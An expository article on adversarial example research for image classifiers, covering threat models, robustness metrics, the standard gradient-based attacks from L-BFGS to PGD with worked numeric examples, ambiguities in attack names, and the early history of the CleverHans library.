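# Attack libraries, named attacks and competitions in adversarial example research

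## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. It is usually a photograph with altered pixels that looks the same to a person but that the model labels, for example, an ostrich. Researchers develop attacks, which produce such inputs, and defenses, which are meant to make models resist them. Between 2016 and 2018, many researchers began to take their attacks from shared software libraries and enter them in public competitions, which helped address a measurement problem that the field had faced from the start.

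### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values x and returns one of K labels. A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the predicted label f(x) is the class with the highest probability. A loss L(x, y) measures how wrong the prediction is when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

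Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. What the attacker needs is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(x, y). It holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x, y).$$

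Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under a linear approximation, the loss rises most when every value changes by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A photograph can have a hundred thousand pixel values, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that this linear behavior is the main cause of the vulnerability, which earlier researchers had attributed to nonlinearity and overfitting.

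### The 2013 result

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r that makes a network assign a chosen label l to an image:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l, \;\; x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The second condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful change. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, with no separate valleys where a search can get stuck, but it is approximate for neural networks.

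The method worked on every image the researchers tried. One of their networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST data set with a test error of 1.64%. An average change of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors. The changed images also caused errors in other networks. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1, images made for one network caused 43% errors in another that had been trained on a separate half of the training data. Random noise of that size caused 2.7% errors.

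Researchers were already studying evasion attacks on other classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors, including support vector machines.

### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In their guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the threat model part of the defense itself. They argue that without one, a defense is either impossible to refute or easy for anyone to refute.

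The main distinction between attack goals is whether the attack is untargeted, and succeeds with any wrong class, or targeted, and aims at one particular wrong class. This choice affects the reported results. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported targeted results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. They describe an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate way of attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result.

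A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and gradients, and a black-box attacker does not. Some black-box attackers can send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. Others cannot, so they compute examples on a model of their own and hope that these also fool the real one, which is called a transfer attack. According to the 2019 guide, researchers should test in the white-box setting, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

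That leaves what the attacker may change. For malware the limits are practical: the file must still run, and someone editing a malicious PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it. For images researchers nearly always limit the size of the change, as measured by an Lp norm:

- L0 counts the changed pixels.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

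The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the threat model allows, measured in the chosen norm. An 8-bit image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128, and under 16/255, to anything from 104 to 136. Some papers write these budgets as 8 and 16, while those that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write them as 0.031 and 0.063.

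The norms can disagree badly about which of two changes is larger. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every pixel by 8/255 | 784 | 0.88 | 0.031 |
| Every pixel by 16/255 | 784 | 1.76 | 0.063 |

The first two changes are about the same size in L2. The first is 32 times as large as the second in L∞, but tiny in L0. A budget in one norm therefore cannot replace a budget in another. Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work suggesting that such norms reasonably approximate how different two images look to people, though they concede that none measures this perfectly. The 2019 guide "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" goes further and calls the whole Lp threat model "highly limited" as a picture of real attackers. It defends using this threat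 model on the grounds that a model that fails under these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

### Two ways of stating robustness

Given a norm and N test images with correct labels, one can fix ε and count. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

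The alternative leaves ε out and asks how far away the nearest error is. The minimum perturbation of an image is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, and its average over the test images describes the model:

$$\rho(x) = \min\{\,\|\delta\|_p : f(x+\delta)\neq y\,\}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(x_i).$$

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) adopted this second definition in the paper that introduced the *Foolbox* software library, and they traced it to Szegedy and colleagues.

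If an image that the model already gets wrong counts as having ρ = 0, then robust accuracy RA(ε) is the share of images with ρ greater than ε. Yet robust accuracy and average minimum perturbation can rank models differently. For example, if model A's minimum perturbation is 0.02 for half of the images and 0.20 for the rest, and model B's is 0.05 for all of them, A has the larger average, 0.11 against 0.05. But at ε = 8/255, B has a robust accuracy of 100% and A has 50%. At ε = 16/255, A still has 50% and B has 0%.

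A single robust accuracy thus depends on the choice of ε, which *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) gives as a reason to prefer the average distance. However, a few very robust images can raise the average enough to hide many fragile ones. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats the curve of robust accuracy against ε as the complete profile of a model. The curve avoids both problems, but it does not fit in one column of a table.

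Each measure goes with a kind of attack. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker tries to cause an error within a given ε, and the result for each image is success or failure. The attacker usually raises the loss as far as possible within that limit, using it as a stand-in for the error because a yes-or-no outcome has no useful gradient. Biggio and colleagues used this kind of attack and increased the maximum distance to simulate stronger attackers. In a minimum-norm attack, which Szegedy and colleagues used, the attacker searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the result for each image is a distance.

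### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Ordinary tests cannot establish the "for all" in the first formula or the "min" in the second, because both concern the worst case. A sample of a few thousand images is enough to estimate average accuracy, but not worst-case performance. The 2019 guide gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that fault.

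Exact answers can be computed for small networks. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we fix which units pass on their input and which return zero, the network is a linear function, and standard methods find the nearest error quickly. But with n units there can be 2ⁿ such cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. Their algorithm avoids most of the cases in practice and handled networks with 300 units.

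Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used that algorithm to check how close an attack comes to the minimum possible distance. They trained an MNIST network with only 72 hidden units and used Carlini and Wagner's method to attack ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn. They then ran a binary search below the distance the attack had found, using the algorithm at each step to check whether a closer adversarial example existed. Under L∞, the algorithm finished in 38 of the 90 cases, in which the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the proven minimum averaged 0.038.

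That is a good result for the attack, but in many individual cases the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% below what the attack had found, because gradient descent had settled in a worse local minimum. The cases that finished were also probably the easy ones, since the attack's average distance over all 90 was 0.063.

Solvers have improved a great deal, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The contest allows at most six hours in total for each set of test problems, and the organizers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When two tools disagree, the organizers accept a claim of an error only if it comes with an input that produces the error.

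For most networks of practical size, researchers rely on attacks to measure robustness. If an attack finds a misclassified image at distance d, the minimum perturbation is at most d. If it finds none within ε, a more thorough search might still succeed. Measured minimum perturbations and measured robust accuracies are therefore upper bounds on the true values. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that an upper bound may be useless if it comes from an attack that often fails. A mathematical proof that no error exists within ε gives a lower bound, but on large networks such proofs take a lot of computation or give loose bounds.

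In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) showed how loose the bound can be. They attacked one MNIST network with 99.08% accuracy in three ways, with ε set to 20 on the 0 to 255 scale. A fast one-step attack found an adversarial example for one test image in 10,000, the method of Szegedy and colleagues for 1.32% of the images, and a new method based on linear programming for 7.15%. Even the last figure is only a minimum, since the new method searched just a part of the space around each image.

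They then retrained the network for two rounds on examples from the older method. The share of vulnerable images fell by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%, when measured with that method. It fell only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the new one, so most of the apparent robustness was resistance to the older method alone.

Stronger attacks did not solve the problem. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that two serious attacks on the same MNIST model gave estimates of its robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points apart.

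### The case for shared code

A high robustness figure can thus result from a strong model or a weak attack. The attack may be a poor method, or a good one with bad settings or a bug in the code. Researchers who propose a defense usually run the attacks on it themselves, and have little reason to be suspicious when those attacks fail. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) similarly note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that a new attack may look strong only because its inventor implemented the opposing defense badly.

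In 2017, Rauber and colleagues advised running as many attacks as possible on each image and keeping the smallest perturbation found. This is sound because the lowest of several upper bounds is still an upper bound. But they found that the code for most published attacks was either unavailable or tied to a single deep learning framework, and that implementations of the same attack differed in many details. Missing code for defenses also slowed researchers down. According to the 2019 guide, a team that examined the defenses from one 2018 conference spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them.

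Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) argue in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which documents the first widely used attack library, that two results are not comparable without standard code, since the better one may only reflect a weaker implementation of the attack. They also promise that with their library a high accuracy "corresponds to a robust model", but this does not follow. Using the same attack makes results comparable but does not make the attack stronger, and a defense that happens to defeat it will score well in every paper. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that running existing attacks with their default settings is not sufficient, however good the attacks, because their designers had tuned them only against defenses that already existed.

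## The attacks of 2013 to 2017 that became the standard list

Seven attacks published between 2013 and 2017 became the usual tests of a defense. The CleverHans report by Papernot and colleagues describes all seven, and most also appear in the reports on the rival libraries Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. All seven use the model's gradients, but they differ in the norm they use to measure the perturbation, how many gradients they compute, and whether they keep the perturbation within a fixed limit or look for the smallest one that causes an error.

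A classifier with three inputs is enough to compare them. Its score is

$$s(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.55,$$

and it assigns class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. At x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) the score is 0.35, so the label is A and the attacker wants B. The gradient of the score is (2, −1, 0.5) at every point.

### L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues could not find the smallest change r for a chosen label l directly, so they solved an easier problem repeatedly. With the squared L2 distance, as Carlini and Wagner restate it, that problem is

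$$\text{minimize } \; c\,\|r\|_2^2 + L(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to } x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The constant c sets how heavily the attack penalizes distance. The attacker picks a value for c, runs an optimizer, checks the label of the result, and tries again with another c. The attack is named after its optimizer, L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The 2013 paper describes a search for the smallest c that produces an adversarial example, but because c multiplies the distance, the largest c that works gives the closest one. Carlini and Wagner later moved c to the other term, so that the smallest working value gives the closest adversarial example.

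In the three-input example with the cross-entropy loss, c = 3.75 puts the solution on the boundary between the classes, at an L2 distance of 0.153. With c = 1, the optimizer goes well past the boundary and stops at 0.41. The attack therefore has to search over c, which makes it slow. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed the attack on a 2015 laptop. It took more than 4 seconds per image on a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds on a larger network for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

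That was too slow for adversarial training, in which the defender keeps generating adversarial examples for the current network and trains on them. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted an attack cheap enough to run at every training step. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Under the linear approximation, this change raises the loss the most within an L∞ budget of ε. In the example with ε = 0.10, x₁ falls to 0.4, x₂ rises to 0.5 and x₃ falls to 0.5. The score drops by 0.10 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35 to zero, so any larger ε produces label B. In general, the ε needed to bring a linear classifier's score to zero is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.35/3.5 = 0.10.

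On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM made a linear softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of images and a neural network 89.4%. Adversarial training reduced the network's error rate on such images to 17.9%. That rate was measured with the same attack used to generate the training examples, which turned out to be an unreliable way to test robustness.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that a network trained on FGSM examples classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but between 86% and 89% of images attacked with FGSM. The paper calls this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to an image, and the computation is so simple that a network can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared with attacks that take many steps. The paper recommends against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other one-step attack that uses the true label.

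### Fewest pixels and the nearest boundary

Two attacks appeared in November 2015, and both look for a small change rather than a fast one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, tried to alter as few pixels as possible. Their method became known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The Jacobian is a table of derivatives, showing how each class output Fⱼ responds to each pixel xᵢ. For a target class t, the attacker gives each pixel a score:

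$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| \quad \text{if } \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} > 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} < 0, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

A high score means brightening the pixel raises the network's output for the target class and lowers its output for the others. The attacker changes the best pixel, recomputes the table and repeats until the network classifies the image as the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a preset maximum. The same formula with the signs reversed finds pixels to darken.

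In the example, brightening helps only at x₂. Darkening helps at x₃ and helps much more at x₁. Lowering x₁ alone by 0.175 brings the score to zero, so changing one input is enough. JSMA would push x₁ all the way to 0, because it sets each chosen pixel to the end of its range. This larger change doesn't increase the L0 distance, which counts only how many pixels changed.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the method searches over pairs. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the target class by 5 but also raises the other classes by a total of 0.1, while brightening a second lowers the target by 0.5 and the others by 6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they do, because they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9. This can happen only if F stands for the logits. With softmax probabilities, any increase in the target class lowers the total of the others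 by the same amount, so the two conditions are equivalent. Researchers used both versions, which Carlini and Wagner labeled JSMA-Z (logits) and JSMA-F (probabilities).

On MNIST, JSMA reached its target 97.1% of the time and changed an average of about 32 of the 784 pixels (4.02%). Each image took less than a second. But the search over pairs of pixels is impractical on large images. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs, while Carlini and Wagner estimated that a single step on a full-size photograph would take 2³⁶ operations. Removing the search over pairs made the success rate fall sharply, so they recorded JSMA as always failing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

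DeepFool was meant as a measuring instrument. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that imprecise attacks lead to misleading conclusions about which classifiers are robust, and that FGSM gives only a coarse estimate of the smallest change. For a linear classifier with weights w, geometry gives the exact answer. The nearest point with a different label lies straight across the boundary:

$$r = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

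In the example, this changes the inputs by −0.133, +0.067 and −0.033, a distance of 0.35/√5.25 ≈ 0.153. L-BFGS found the same point, but only after a search over c.

A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool repeats the calculation until the label changes. At each step, it replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, computes the distance to the boundary with each other class, and moves to the nearest boundary. Finally, it multiplies the total change by 1.02 so that the image crosses the boundary instead of landing exactly on it. The procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest possible change. It cannot aim at a chosen class because it always moves toward the nearest boundary.

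DeepFool took 110 milliseconds and FGSM took 20 on the same MNIST network where L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds. DeepFool's average change was 0.20 times the L2 length of the image, compared with 0.25 for L-BFGS and 1.0 for FGSM. The gap with FGSM is partly due to measuring the changes in L2, since FGSM works in L∞. The DeepFool paper also gives a formula for L∞, which divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, it gives exactly the same point as FGSM at 0.10.

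| Change to (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) | New point | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.10 | (0.400, 0.500, 0.500) | 3 | 0.173 | 0.100 |
| DeepFool in L2 | (0.367, 0.467, 0.567) | 3 | 0.153 | 0.133 |
| x₁ alone | (0.325, 0.400, 0.600) | 1 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

All three changes reach the boundary, and each is the smallest in just one norm.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, were mainly interested in whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the printout. Many did. The paper's more lasting contribution was a simple extension of FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM):

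$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\big)\big\}.$$

Each step is an FGSM step with a smaller size α. If a pixel has then moved more than ε from its original value, clipping moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. Clipping also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. They used α = 1 on that scale and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This is slightly more than the number of steps needed to move a pixel by ε.

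The extra steps don't improve the attack on a linear classifier, because the gradient has the same sign everywhere. In the three-input example, ten steps of 0.01 end exactly where one step of 0.10 does. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier.

One rectified linear unit is enough to change this. Let the new score be

$$\tilde{s}(x) = s(x) + 3\max(0,\; x_2 - 0.45).$$

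At the starting point x₂ is 0.4, so the unit outputs zero, the gradient is the same as before, and FGSM still raises x₂. But once x₂ passes 0.45, raising it further increases the score and cancels most of the gain from changing the other two inputs. FGSM now needs ε = 0.40 to reach the boundary. BIM computes a new gradient at each step, so it stops raising x₂ near 0.45 and keeps lowering x₁ and x₃. With small enough steps it crosses the boundary just above ε = 0.12, which is the true minimum. Testing this classifier with FGSM alone would overestimate its robustness more than threefold. A deep network has many thousands of such units, and a large step can switch many of them at once.

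Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network even at the smallest budget they tried, ε = 2. Accuracy stayed at roughly that level up to ε = 32 and approached zero only near ε = 128, where the noise makes the picture unrecognizable to people too. BIM did more damage than FGSM at budgets below ε = 48 and left the picture intact.

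They also introduced a targeted version. ImageNet has many similar classes, and an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. The targeted version lowers the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so a dog might be classified as an airplane. It made the network misclassify most images, even with fairly small perturbations.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

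Carlini and Wagner designed their attack in 2016 to test one defense, defensive distillation, which had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, and removes the division when the network is in use.

Carlini and Wagner found that defensive distillation blocked the attacks mostly by making their gradient computations fail numerically. Training with T = 100 makes the logits about 100 times as large. When the trained network is run without dividing the logits by T, the softmax gives one class a probability so close to 1 that, in 32-bit numbers, the other probabilities and the gradient often round to exactly zero. L-BFGS, DeepFool and JSMA-F then have no gradient to follow. Dividing the logits by T again before computing the loss was enough to make L-BFGS work. The same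 change did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Their solution was to avoid the softmax altogether. For a target class t and logits Z, they minimize

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The function f measures how far the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score. With κ = 0, f is positive until the attack succeeds and zero afterwards, so the optimizer can then lower the objective only by reducing the distance. If the score in the three-input example is the difference between two logits, the L2 distance is 0.153 for every c above 0.134, compared with 0.41 for the cross-entropy loss with c = 1.

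The logit difference also had an advantage on real networks. "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven versions of the objective function f on 1,000 MNIST examples. With randomly chosen target classes, the average L2 distance was 3.47 for the logit difference and 4.35 for cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had used. Three versions built on probabilities found an adversarial example only about half of the time.

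The method keeps pixels in the range from 0 to 1 by optimizing a new variable w and setting x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), rather than by clipping. A binary search then finds the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In the comparison of loss functions, this search took 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each, or up to 200,000 gradients for one image and one target, compared with one gradient for FGSM.

Raising κ makes the attack continue until the target class leads by a margin. The resulting examples are further from the original but more likely to fool other models. Carlini and Wagner proposed using them as a transfer test for defenses.

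The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example. For L∞, minimizing the norm directly fails because the norm depends only on the largest change, and the optimizer swings back and forth between two pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by a tenth after each success.

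All three versions succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. On the undefended MNIST network with random targets, the L0 version changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for the better variant of JSMA. The L2 version had a smaller advantage over DeepFool, with a distance of 1.36 against 2.11 for the easiest target class. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, BIM did better than the L∞ version, with an average distance of 0.0078 against 0.0092, and was about ten times as fast. This result contradicts the paper's claim that its attacks find closer examples than earlier ones in every case.

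### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from training. They wanted network weights θ that keep the loss low even after the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The attack tries to solve the inner maximization, and the defense tries to solve the outer minimization. In practice the attack finds only a local maximum, so the strength of the defense depends on how close that is to the global maximum.

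Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the same update as BIM, but the first point is a random one within the budget:

$$x_0 = x + u, \quad u \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^m, \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi\big\{x_k + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\big)\big\}.$$

The projection Π moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it, which for L∞ is the same as clipping. The random start lets the attacker run the search many times from different points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

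Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended at many far-apart local maxima with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, so a network that resisted PGD would resist all such attacks. They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist, and argued only that gradient methods would struggle to find them. Their evidence came from networks with usable gradients, so it does not cover defenses that make gradients misleading, as distillation had.

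Measured robustness still depended on the settings. They trained one MNIST network against PGD with ε = 0.3 and one CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, and attacked each in several ways:

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
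| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, best of 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

The shorter runs could not search the whole allowed region. On CIFAR-10, seven steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 14/255, but the range from −8/255 to +8/255 is 16/255 wide. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the range is 0.6 wide. A run that starts at a random point near one edge may therefore never reach a stronger perturbation at the other.

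Later attacks changed other parts of the same loop. The momentum iterative method steps along a running average of past gradients, and Auto-PGD (2020) adjusts the step size during the attack.

### What the names refer to

The name "projected gradient descent" soon drew criticism. In the report on the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues called it "somewhat confusing" because mathematicians already used the term for a general optimization method. They also noted that BIM follows the gradient and projects too, so the name does not identify the random start, which is the only new part. Carlini and Wagner had used the same term in 2016 for clipping pixels to their legal range, which is a different use of projection.

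The libraries still listed BIM and PGD as separate attacks. CleverHans called its version of PGD "MadryEtAl" and gave it the same parameters as BIM, plus a switch for the random start. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) also lists the two separately. Papers were less consistent. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (2019) credits PGD to Kurakin and his co-authors and gives the BIM formula for it. There is some basis for this, since Mądry and colleagues wrote that the earlier multi-step attack was "essentially" PGD. But the name "PGD" in a results table doesn't show whether the attack began at a random point.

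The name "C&W" is similarly ambiguous. In the 2016 paper, it refers to a loss, an optimizer, a change of variables and a search for the constant c, which are used together to find the nearest misclassified input. In the tables of Mądry and colleagues, "CW" means only the loss, which they used in PGD with a fixed L∞ budget. Their CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy against 30 steps of this attack. Two papers that report robustness to C&W may therefore have tested different norms with different kinds of attack.

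Even the name FGSM, for an attack with one line of code and one parameter, has been used for more than one method. The formula takes the sign of the gradient, which is the best step only under L∞, so it fixes the norm. Papernot and colleagues print the formula without the sign. Taken literally, this is a different attack, which Rauber and colleagues list in Foolbox as "Gradient Attack". To compare FGSM and BIM with their own method, Carlini and Wagner also searched for the smallest ε that worked, which turns a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one. Foolbox built such a search into its standard FGSM. The name L-BFGS is also ambiguous, because it refers only to an optimizer. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a later paper used the same name for a version with a different search for c.

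Some researchers added part of the missing information to the name. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), for example, lists its first attack as "FGSM (L∞, Untargeted)". Names like this still leave out the budget and, for iterative attacks, the step size and the number of steps and starts. Anyone who did not choose these values got the library's defaults, and each library also had its own implementation.

The table below describes the attacks as their inventors published them.

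| Attack | Year | Norm | Type | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 2013 | L2 | Minimum-norm | Targeted |
| FGSM | 2014 | L∞ | Fixed-budget | Untargeted; a targeted version lowers the loss for the target class |
| JSMA | 2015 | L0 | Minimum-norm, up to a maximum number of pixels | Targeted |
| DeepFool | 2015 | L2, with formulas for other norms | Minimum-norm | Untargeted only |
| BIM | 2016 | L∞ | Fixed-budget | Both |
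| Carlini and Wagner | 2016 | L2, L0 and L∞ versions | Minimum-norm | Targeted; untargeted by keeping the closest result |
| PGD | 2017 | L∞, also run with L2 budgets | Fixed-budget | Mostly untargeted |

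## CleverHans and the reference implementation, 2016 to 2018

Before 2016, researchers who wanted to attack a classifier mostly wrote their own code or adapted scripts from the attack's inventors. But a University of Cagliari group that included Biggio had registered one general tool, the Python library AdversariaLib, on the code-hosting site SourceForge in 2013, three years before CleverHans appeared. Its only attack was the gradient descent method that the group had used against malware detectors. Users could run it on any supervised classifier in the machine-learning library scikit-learn and on simple neural networks.

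An experiment in AdversariaLib started from a setup file that listed the classifiers, the attack and their parameters. A script then split the data, trained each classifier, attacked it and stored the results (Corona, Biggio and Maiorca, *AdversariaLib*, 2016). The user could also restrict what the attacker knew, in which case the library trained a substitute classifier on examples that the target had labeled, and attacked the substitute. The group held that a security test should start from the adversary's goal, knowledge and abilities, which then determine the choice of attack, whereas CleverHans users started with the name of an attack.

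*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, July 2017) listed five open-source tools: CleverHans, AdversariaLib, ALFASVMLib, deep-pwning and textfool. Of these, papers on image classifiers adopted CleverHans.

### Origin and name

Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, and Nicolas Papernot, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, created CleverHans. They released it on September 19, 2016, and posted the first version of their technical report two weeks later. In December, Papernot and Goodfellow (2016) wrote in *Breaking things is easy*, the first post on the project's blog, that researchers knew many ways to attack models and very few ways to defend them. They hoped for better defenses within a year and offered the library as a way to benchmark how vulnerable a model was.

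Goodfellow later moved to Google Brain, and the code moved from OpenAI's GitHub account to the one for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, records both addresses and a total of 140 contributors to the code.

The name CleverHans comes from a talk by Bob Sturm, "Clever Hans, Clever Algorithms", and a related paper on programs that analyze music. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but picked up the answer from the people around it, and failed when it could not see their faces. For the maintainers of CleverHans, the horse stood for models that score well on ordinary test data without understanding the task. A defense can have the same fault, and label leaking is an example.

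### Model, Attack and generate()

Version 2.0.0, in August 2017, gave all the attacks a common form. The user wraps a network in a Model object, which can return the logits, the probabilities or the output of an inner layer for any input. An Attack object takes that Model and has a method named generate(). Two lines are enough to attack a network:

```
attack = FastGradientMethod(model)
x_adv = attack.generate(x, eps=0.3)
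```

Users can try another attack by changing the class name and the parameters, and contributors can add a new one by writing a class with its own generate() method.

At the time, TensorFlow programs first described a calculation as a graph of operations, then ran it on data. The generate() method adds the attack to that graph and returns an expression for the adversarial example, not a finished image. The generate_np() method runs the calculation on actual images and returns the adversarial examples as arrays of numbers.

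According to the documentation for CleverHans' *attacks module*, supplying the correct label as y makes an attack untargeted, and supplying a label as y_target makes it targeted. If the user supplies neither, the library runs an untargeted attack with the model's own prediction as the label. This default avoids label leaking, because the perturbation then depends on that prediction and not on the true label.

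Some attacks in CleverHans reuse others. In v2.1.0, the basic iterative method calls the one-step attack, FastGradientMethod, at every step, with the step size in place of ε, and then clips the total change. An error in FastGradientMethod would therefore have weakened the iterative method too.

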